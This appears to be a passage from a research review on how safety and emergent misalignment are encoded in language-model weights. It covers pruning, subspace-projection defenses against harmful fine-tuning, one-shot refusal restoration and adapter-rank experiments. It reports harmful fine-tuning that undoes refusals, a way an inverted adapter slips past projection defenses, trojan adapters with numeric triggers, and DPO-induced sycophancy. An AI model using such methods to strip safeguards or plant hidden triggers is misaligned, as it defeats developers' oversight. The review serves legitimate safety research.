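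Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training not only teaches a model when to refuse but also compresses harmful generation, gathering the components that matter most into a small set of weights that ordinary answers need less. Results from other models partly support this. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, behaves like the OLMo model before DPO, with the reduction falling from 90% to 40% once refusal is gone. The reduction is 57% for pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with prefilling, compared with 95% for the instruction-tuned version. Pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, however, already reaches 97%. Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained examples of refusals, since it often refuses or adds warnings before any fine-tuning. In the Qwen family, the separation between the weights for harmful and ordinary answers also varied with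 model size. It was absent at 1.5 billion parameters and clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

OLMo's training data make it hard to attribute the change at the DPO stage to safety training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, only about 27,000 of the 260,000 DPO prompts came from safety datasets, compared with 110,000 in supervised fine-tuning. Many of the preference pairs consisted simply of an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The reinforcement learning that followed used general chat, mathematics and code.

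DPO on such data can change behavior even when the data contain no examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage, although they found no examples of this in the preference data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between better and worse answers mattered. Compression might be a similar side effect. Orgad and colleagues call DPO only a possible cause and say that isolating it would take a controlled experiment. One such experiment would repeat the DPO stage without the safety prompts.

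Greater separability (how cleanly researchers can cut harmful answers out of a model) didn't make the model safer in ordinary use. On the developers' safety tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 in its final version. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers. On the paper's two sets of harmful requests, the rate was 3.0% and 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% and 9.8% in the final model.

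The OLMo results complicate the compact switch reading. The toy model of a switch, y = g(x)·F(x), assumes that fine-tuning changes the gate g and leaves the machinery F unchanged. Here training seems to have reorganized F too, so a later fine-tuning run would then act on machinery that earlier post-training had helped to shape. But separability depends on ordinary answers as well as harmful ones, so it could also increase if DPO made ordinary answers less dependent on the weights in question. The pruning curves alone can't distinguish this from compression.

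### Pruning before emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues then applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, using three datasets of 6,000 examples each: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000, and used those answers to select weights. They then set these weights to zero in a copy of the original model and fine-tuned the pruned copy on the same 5,000 examples.

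The pruned copies gave fewer misaligned answers to open-ended questions, counting only coherent answers unrelated to the training subject. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. As with harmful answers, the sets of weights for the three subjects overlapped more with one another than with the weights for trivia. Pruning for the extreme sports data made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model noticeably worse at coding.

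Orgad and colleagues checked that the pruned copies had still learned the bad advice by having a judge model rate how strongly each model showed the trained behavior on the 1,000 prompts used to select the weights. Models without fine-tuning scored close to zero out of 10. The fine-tuned models scored high, with very little difference between pruned and unpruned copies. Pruning had limited the behavior's spread to other subjects without making the bad advice harder to learn.

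This supports the idea that fine-tuning has an existing target in the original model, because the broad effect partly depended on the deleted weights, which were already there. However, the selection used answers from a model after the bad training, so inspecting the original model alone could not have identified these weights.

They are also different weights from the ones behind harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues removed the harmful-answer weights and then fine-tuned on the bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases, and by much less. This result agrees with the distinction between complying with harmful requests and giving misaligned answers to innocent ones. It fits less well with their own explanation, that compression has packed harmful abilities so closely together that training on one affects the rest. If emergent misalignment arose through the compressed set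 of weights for harmful answers, removing that set should have blocked it more reliably.

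## Whether any subspace of the weights holds safety and nothing else

Pruning selects individual weights, which can be anywhere in a matrix. Many defenses against unsafe fine-tuning instead assume that safety occupies a small subspace whose directions each combine many weights. If a subspace held safety and nothing else, a developer could protect it and let customers fine-tune the model in every other direction.

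The usual way to look for this subspace is to subtract a pretrained model from its aligned version:

V = W_aligned − W_base

A defense then treats the strongest singular directions of V as the safety subspace. Like the Llama update that Jain and colleagues studied, V mixes safety with everything else the model learned in post-training. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, state the assumption in its full form: the safety subspace is low-rank, stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities. (They estimate it from activations during refusals, as ActSVD does, and not from V.)

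### How a projection defense works

Let the columns of U be the k strongest output directions of V. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto them, and any later update splits into two parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

Defenses differ on which part of a fine-tuning update to keep. Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues, keeps the part inside the subspace. The reasoning is that alignment training moved the model along these directions, so further movement along them should be safe. Other methods keep the part outside, so that new training can't disturb what safety depends on. Safe LoRA can only work if the subspace holds more than safety, because otherwise its projection would delete everything the customer wanted to teach.

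Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, soften this projection. They take enough singular directions of V to cover 95% of its energy, and build one projector for the output side (P_L) and one for the input side (P_R). Together these divide a trained adapter's update into four blocks. The block inside both subspaces, P_LΔWP_R, stays as it is. Each of the other three is multiplied by

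γ = 1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05·E_total)

and E is energy, the sum of squared entries. Suppose the inside block holds 40% of the energy and the others hold 30%, 20% and 10%. The denominator is then 0.45, and the three blocks shrink to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.82 of their size. A final singular value decomposition cuts the result back to the adapter's original rank.

This kind of projection preserves both a direction in the subspace and its opposite. An adapter pointing exactly opposite to the strongest directions of V would therefore pass through unchanged, even though it would undo alignment training.

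Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, deal with the sign by using a gradient instead of V. They estimate how a safety score changes with each weight, using a judge model's verdicts on answers to 50 harmful prompts, and take the 32 strongest singular components of that gradient. For component i, with output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ, the number

cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ

measures how far the task update moves along it. If cᵢ is positive, the movement should make the model safer and ASCENT leaves it alone. If cᵢ is negative, ASCENT divides it by 1 + wᵢ², where wᵢ² is the component's share of the 32 components' energy. The shares sum to 1, so no component loses more than half its size, and an average one loses about 3%. Most of the protection seems to come from a second step, calibration, which adds a small update along the safety gradient every 16 training steps.

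### Restoring refusals with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a compact safety signal. They fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then trained them for ten epochs on a single example that an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates. The example was a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table gives attack success on 330 harmful requests.

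| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

OpenAI's fine-tuning interface requires at least ten examples, and training on ten brought GPT-4.1 from 96.4% back to zero. One refusal example was also enough to repair a model trained on 1,000 harmful examples. When the harmful examples were mixed into math training, the repair changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

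The choice of example mattered. On Llama-2, a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4% and one about financial advice left it at 15.2%, while three general refusals brought it to 0.3% or less. The tests of ordinary ability covered database queries, math, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could have missed a model that refused too readily.

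One example can't teach a model which of 330 requests are harmful, so the harmful fine-tuning must have left that knowledge and the ability to refuse in place, and the repair turned refusal back on. The compact switch reading predicts this kind of quick regrowth, in this case of safety behavior.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the safety gradient, the matrix of changes that the refusal example calls for. Its energy is concentrated in a few singular directions:

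| Directions counted | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Top 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Top 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

They also edited the weights directly along the strongest directions of the gradient. The main text reports that 20 directions are enough to restore safety, and the appendix reports that using 50 brings the model close to the original. Edits smaller than about 0.8 times the standard size left many attacks successful, and edits larger than 1.2 times the standard size made the model refuse harmless requests.

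Like the spectra of updates, these gradient spectra need a baseline. Each token contributes a rank-1 term to a weight matrix's gradient, so the gradient of an example with T tokens has rank at most T. Zhang and colleagues define the safety gradient on a single short example, so some of its concentration in a few directions follows from the example's length. They report no spectrum for a harmless example of the same length, so their results don't show that safety gradients are unusually low-rank.

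Their convergence theorem has a similar gap, because it assumes that the curvature of the loss has low rank, while the spectra describe the gradient. Under that assumption, the number of training steps needed grows with the curvature's effective rank and not with the number of parameters, which would explain why Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs.

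### Testing the subspace directly

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest directions of V are specific to safety. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also examined a second weight difference, obtained by training base models only on safe answers. As controls, they used randomly selected singular directions of V and the singular directions of a random matrix.

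In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They measured how much of each update lies in the top k directions with the energy-kept ratio:

E_k(ΔW) = ‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here P_k projects onto those directions and ‖·‖² is energy. The ratios for the harmful and math updates both grew in proportion to k, and both matched the random controls. If harmful training mainly disturbed safety directions, the harmful update should have had a higher ratio than the math update.

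They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting model. The table shows the results when the subspace contained half of all directions. Harm scores run from 1 to 5. The random half of the directions comes from a random matrix.

| Model | Math: aligned | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harm: aligned | Random half | Top half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
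| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

At the same energy, the top directions had more effect than random ones, whether the training taught math or harmful behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally.

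"Equally" may be too strong. In Llama-2-7B, the top half produced 52% of the full increase in harm and the random half 25%. For math, the figures were 60% and 50%. The Qwen models show the same pattern. The math differences are only 0.01 to 0.03, and 0.01 is about 13 test problems, so the pattern could be noise, but the data are also consistent with a modest bias toward harm.

The second experiment was closer to what a defense has to do. The researchers fine-tuned on a mix of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top directions from the resulting update. This lowered math accuracy more than removing random directions did, for about the same reduction in harm. If there were a separate safety subspace, harm would have fallen faster than math accuracy. This result comes from the plots. The captions of the accompanying tables describe keeping the top directions instead, and the scores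 rise with k, as they would if directions were kept. In those tables, the top half of Llama-2-7B's mixed update is as harmful as a random half (2.15 for both), which weakens the hint of selectivity, though a difference remains in the two larger Qwen models.

### Comparing subspaces with each other

Safety might still occupy some other subspace. If it did, alignment training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways, and their updates should share directions that math training leaves alone. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the sharing with mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two updates, they took the fewest output directions that cover a chosen fraction of its energy. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, numbering k₁ and k₂,

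MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, the expected overlap is 0.24 if each subspace has 1,000 dimensions and d is 4,096.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the highlighted layers, the largest overlap was between the math and harmful updates, perhaps partly because both started from the aligned model with the same optimizer settings, whereas the alignment update started from the base model. That shared starting point can't explain why, in the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the math and safety updates.

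The last experiment compared activations instead of weights, using hidden states from 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with math. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is not linearly separable, but overlap doesn't test that, because two groups of activations can vary mostly along the same directions and still differ reliably along a direction in which both vary little. The classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on attention heads did separate harmful from harmless instructions.

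They accept that single directions can control refusal, citing Andy Arditi and colleagues, who stopped refusals by removing one direction from the residual stream. But they object that this shows control at particular layers of one checkpoint, not a stable subspace used only for safety.

The weight results were the same for a Llama-3.2-1B model given safety training with DPO, and for projections restricted to single layers of the smallest Qwen model. Projection barely changed general knowledge scores or refusals of harmless prompts in the two Qwen models tested, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the harm scores.

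### Low-rank does not mean exclusive

The one-shot repair and the failed search for a safety subspace are compatible, because a low-rank safety gradient can lie in directions that also matter for other abilities. Suppose safety improves fastest along direction a and math along direction b, and the cosine between them is 0.9. Each gradient has rank one, the lowest possible, but removing a from a math update would delete 0.9² = 81% of the update's squared norm. A short step along a can still restore refusals without much effect on math, if the mechanism for refusing is intact and math performance is robust to a step of that size.

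In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues report that the gradient from one general refusal overlaps the average gradient from the whole safety set by 0.75 to 0.94, measured with essentially the MSO formula. This shows that refusal examples push the weights in similar directions, but not whether math examples do too, so it doesn't change the conclusion above. The average over 256 examples may also span so many directions that overlap would be high by chance.

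ASCENT provides a more direct test, since its calibration step follows the safety gradient's 32 strongest components. Applied once, without the rest of the method, calibration lowered attack success by 13.4 points on average, but it also lowered task performance by 2.5 to 4.0 points in all eight combinations of model and task. An update that affected only safety should have left task performance unchanged. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that safety and task gradients conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is weaker evidence, because even unrelated gradients would conflict, in the sense of having a negative dot product, about half the time.

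The strongest evidence for a safety-only subspace comes from Zhou and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data, which raised its safe-response rate on one benchmark from 87% to 98% but cut its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the part of this update inside the LSSF subspace to the original model, safety again reached 98% and IFEval stayed at 81.9. The projection separated the safety gain from the damage, but this doesn't show that the subspace is isolated from general ability. They didn't test whether useful training along the same directions would be just as effective, which is the test that the top directions of V failed.

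The sparse weights behind harmful answers are also consistent with the negative result. Changes to any fixed set of weights form a linear subspace of the full weight space, but singular vectors are poorly suited to finding it. A matrix of scattered weights can have high rank, so projecting onto a few output directions would mix those weights with the ones around them. The experiments tested only subspaces built from the strongest singular directions of particular updates, so they don't show that no linear subspace captures safety.

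The energy-kept ratio and MSO, as used here, also cover only one side of each matrix. P_k multiplies ΔW from the left, so it selects what the update adds to the output, not which inputs trigger it. Jain and colleagues found that safe and unsafe prompts differed in how strongly they activated an update's input directions. Math training and safety training could write to the same output directions in response to different inputs, and neither measure would detect the difference.

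### Which defenses depend on a separate subspace

The negative result casts doubt most directly on methods that treat the main directions of V as safety directions, such as Safe LoRA and CSULoRA. It is also relevant to AsFT, which, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), penalizes any movement away from the direction between an unaligned and an aligned model.

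Marchenko Breneur and colleagues concede that their subspace may be entangled with other learning, and present CSULoRA as a practical correction without a guarantee. Their results are good for a method whose premise is in doubt. They fine-tuned two models on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones:

| Model | Method | Attack success | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% |
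| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Before fine-tuning | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Ordinary LoRA | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Safe LoRA | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked on one model and failed on the other. In the ASCENT experiments, which used only harmless training data, it lowered attack success by just 1.5 to 6.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. CSULoRA removed nearly all the harm while keeping 60% of the instruction-following gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. This is much better than the proportional losses that Ponkshe and colleagues found. A phrase-matching test counted the refusals, so some of these answers may be misclassified.

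Other defenses can do without a subspace that belongs to safety alone. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) collects the inputs X that reach a layer while the model refuses harmful prompts, then multiplies each update by a matrix Π chosen so that ΔWΠX ≈ 0. The layer's output on those inputs hardly changes:

(W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX

This holds whatever else the directions in X encode, provided the layer's inputs don't shift during training. With entanglement, however, the layer can't learn new responses to harmless requests that produce similar inputs.

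*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the design. It estimates a subspace for general ability, removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in that subspace, and trains on the remainder. This requires only that part of the safety gradient lie outside the ability subspace. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the gradient's energy would remain.

Another reply is that researchers have looked for the subspace in the wrong coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper proves that safety directions can be recovered from such features to any accuracy, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error. The proof assumes that a fixed set of safety-relevant features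 exists, so it can't establish that there is a safety subspace. Li and colleagues, who identified different safety weights depending on which of ten datasets they used, doubt that there is one. They suggest that safety emerges from components with a large influence on the model generally.

The other part of the assumption, that the subspace stays stable during training, is also doubtful. Qi and colleagues measured how much the safety gradient's strongest components changed direction during ordinary fine-tuning with ASCENT. Their cosine similarity with the starting components stayed above 0.8 for 16 steps in all 16 combinations of model and task, then fell below 0.8 in at least one. A subspace computed once before training may therefore be out of date well before training ends, which is why ASCENT keeps re-estimating it.

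Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with other defenses but not with the same shrinking rule applied to a random subspace of equal size. Weakening an adapter somewhat in any way might restore refusals while preserving instruction following. If so, the directions of V would have little to do with the method's success.

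## How adapter rank affects broad misalignment

Researchers also test how compact a behavior can be by limiting the update's rank before training. They train adapters of different ranks on the same bad data and compare how broadly the resulting models misbehave. If a rank-1 adapter is enough to produce broad misbehavior, the behavior doesn't need a complicated update. If the misbehavior fades at higher ranks, the rank limit may be part of the cause.

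### What a rank-1 adapter can do

Like any rank-1 update, a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one column b to the output of its matrix:

α·b·(a·x)

The trainer chooses the constant α, and at rank r the usual multiplier is α/r. The adapter can add a lot of b for some tokens and almost none for others, and it subtracts b when the number is negative. It can't add one direction for questions about money and another for questions about marriage.

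The effect on the residual stream depends on which matrix the adapter modifies. The MLPs in Qwen models contain three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_up·x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An adapter on W_down adds b directly to the stream, so every change it makes at that layer lies along one direction. For an adapter on W_up, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives the change as

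(a·x)·W_down(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ b)

The gate rescales the entries of b differently for each token, so the direction that reaches the residual stream varies even though the update has rank 1.

A rank-1 adapter can act on only some inputs. The same paper trains such adapters as trojans, hidden behaviors triggered by a numerical code at the end of a sentence. For wrong codes, including some that differ from the correct one by one digit, the training target is the original model's continuation. A single row can thus serve as a fairly specific detector. If an adapter causes misbehavior on all kinds of questions, that is due to what it learned rather than a limit of rank 1.

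### Misalignment from a single adapter

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 adapters can produce emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the effect holds across fine-tuning methods, "down to single rank-1 adapters". According to Drake and Eberstadt, Turner's group found emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning for models of up to 14 billion and adapters for the larger ones. The group's training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

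Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the risky financial advice. They compared a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. In both setups, misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions rose sharply soon after training began.

Low-rank updates can still be large in magnitude. Rao and colleagues set α to 256 for the single adapter and 64 for the rank-32 ones, so the usual multipliers (α divided by rank) would be 256 and 2. In a student replication on the same 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter on one W_down matrix was trained on bad medical advice with α set to 64. When the adapter's output was multiplied by five during testing, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.5% after 200 training steps to 17.5% after 800. Much of this misalignment did not appear at the adapter's trained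 strength.

Turner's group also reported that the adapter's direction rotates sharply at one point in training, which suggested a sudden switch to misalignment. Rao and colleagues looked for this rotation by comparing the adapter's vectors five steps before and five steps after each point in training. They found a sharp rotation around step 200 when they first trained on risky advice, but not in the later phases, when they trained on safe advice and then risky advice again. They conclude that such rotations don't consistently track misaligned behavior.

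Adapters on a single layer can also cause misalignment when the training data is insecure code. In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, adapters on layer 21 or layer 41 alone caused clear misalignment. An adapter on layer 31 had a moderate effect, and one on layer 51 had almost none. Rank-32 adapters generally had a stronger effect than rank-4 adapters, and all the adapters made the model less coherent.

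### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the fine-tuning method matters when the data stays the same. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B models on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, either with rank-32 adapters on every linear layer or by full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same prompt format and batch size, and both ran for 750 training steps. The rates below combine four random seeds, with 3,200 answers per cell. They are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones and ones written as code, so they are lower than rates calculated from coherent answers alone.

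| Starting model | Method | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Rank-32 adapters | 3.41% | 0.09% |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Pretrained only | Rank-32 adapters | 1.84% | 0.44% |
| Pretrained only | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Insecure code caused significantly more misalignment than secure code when models were trained with adapters, but with full fine-tuning the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern also appears in the pretrained model, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training. The adapters caused misalignment in four of five seeds, counting an additional reference run. In the fifth, the instruction-tuned model gave one misaligned answer in 800, the same as its secure-code control.

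The two methods used different learning rates and training programs, which could have caused the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the adapters with the full fine-tuning program and learning rate, the instruction-tuned model still gave misaligned answers 3.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning brought back a little misalignment, with 7 misaligned answers in 800 compared with 1 for secure code.

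A more serious problem is that the fully fine-tuned model answered most of the questions in code. In one run, 702 of 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose, which left few answers that could reveal a misaligned opinion. But the run with the lower learning rate produced 429 coherent prose answers, and 1.6% of them were misaligned, compared with 6.1% in the reference run with adapters. Asking a fully fine-tuned coding model to reason step by step raised its share of prose to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of its coherent prose was misaligned. The tendency to answer in code therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

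### Rank or training dose

Drake and Eberstadt varied adapter rank at a fixed learning rate of 0.00001, using one seed. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among coherent prose answers, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The rank-1 adapters were on every linear layer, so the model received 448 rank-1 updates, far more than in the experiments with a single adapter.

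Rank affects more than the number of available directions. At the same learning rate, a higher-rank adapter also fits the training data better in the same number of steps. To see whether this mattered, they repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. Here the runs are in order of final training loss, which is lower when the model fits the data better:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
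|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

They had predicted that rank 1 would cause more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and the rank-64 adapter still caused 5.1% misalignment. They therefore attribute the trend to training dose, meaning how much the adapter can learn at a given rank and learning rate, rather than to rank alone.

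The prose column fits this explanation well. When runs of all ranks are ordered by loss, the misalignment rate rises to a single peak and then declines as the loss falls. But every rank-64 adapter reached a lower loss than every rank-1 adapter. Because no runs of different ranks can be compared at the same loss, the data can't establish whether rank has any effect beyond the dose.

Full fine-tuning doesn't fit the same curve. With the shared training program, it ended at a loss of 0.20 to 0.22, versus 0.16 to 0.17 for the rank-32 adapters. If loss alone determined misalignment, full fine-tuning should have been close to the peak. At the lowest learning rate tested, its loss of 0.159 matched the adapters', yet only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned. The difference in misalignment between the methods evidently depends on more than how far training went.

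It's also unclear whether higher-rank adapters learned the intended task better. Drake and Eberstadt report that the rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64. But as a share of coherent code, insecure code was about the same at both ranks (10.3% and 10.2%).

The pattern didn't appear in the smaller 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank. These runs used one seed and one learning rate, and a rank-1 adapter may learn nothing if the learning rate is unsuitable. This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a single rank-1 adapter can misalign the 14-billion-parameter model, because those adapters were trained on harmful advice instead of code.

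Schreiber and Goldstein kept the rank at 32 and tested checkpoints throughout training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before they became measurably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was still unaffected at step 8 of 40. In the Qwen experiments, by contrast, misalignment was strongest in adapters that fitted the data relatively poorly. Both results could occur if misalignment rises and then falls as a model learns the task, but the peak would have to come at very different points in different models. How well a model has learned the task therefore isn't enough to predict how misaligned it will be.

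### A sweep that peaked near rank 50

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, had already tested the idea that limited rank causes misalignment. Cundy proposed that an adapter with few directions can't easily build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies an existing persona that prefers such code. Cundy compares this to method acting. If the explanation is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank couldn't learn anything and one with a very high rank could learn the task directly, as full fine-tuning does.

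Cundy trained adapters of 18 ranks, from 2 to 512, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three seeds for each rank. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

Cundy acknowledges that the evidence for the peak is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect, while others showed different patterns. Models with a lower loss also wrote more of their answers as code, which the judge tended to score as incoherent, so some of the decline at high ranks may come from the scoring. Above rank 192, Cundy had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it in memory, and part of the decline coincides with this change. Significant misalignment remained at high ranks, which Cundy notes shouldn't happen if limited rank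 is the only cause. Memory limits also prevented a comparison with full fine-tuning.

Rank 64 produces close to the most misalignment in Cundy's sweep and close to the least in Drake and Eberstadt's. A difference in dose can explain this, because changing only the learning rate in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments was enough to reverse the order of ranks 1 and 64. The task alone therefore doesn't determine which rank produces the most misalignment. The two sweeps also used different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, and Cundy didn't vary the learning rate, so we can't tell how much of the discrepancy comes from the dose.

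### Data that is openly harmful

Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent broad misalignment when the training answers are visibly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison with bad medical advice. They used good medical advice as the control and ran one seed.

| Training data | Adapters, pretrained | Adapters, instruction-tuned | Full, pretrained | Full, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
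| Insecure code | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |

With either method, training on bad medical advice made more than a fifth of answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning on this advice also raised the rate to about 24% in the 7-billion-parameter model, which insecure code had barely affected.

The misalignment from full fine-tuning on the medical data was spread over many directions in the weight update. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the update from its strongest directions, misalignment returned gradually as they added more. Yet rank-32 adapters trained on the same data produced at least as much misalignment, so a low-rank update can produce the same broad behavior, as with the ordinary skills in the earlier comparison of imposed and measured rank.

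In smaller models, a higher rank can even make misalignment worse. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at three ranks, using datasets of sycophancy, insecure code and bad medical advice. The table gives the share of scorable answers that were misaligned, with one seed per run:

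| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| Combined | 7% | 23% | 29% |

Nghiem and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on subtle misinformation and risky financial advice, and every run produced misalignment in 17% to 37% of answers. On the misinformation data, Qwen had reached only 12% to 18% with rank-16 adapters, but full fine-tuning raised this to 28% to 34%. They suggest that the low rank suppressed misalignment and that Qwen isn't inherently more resistant.

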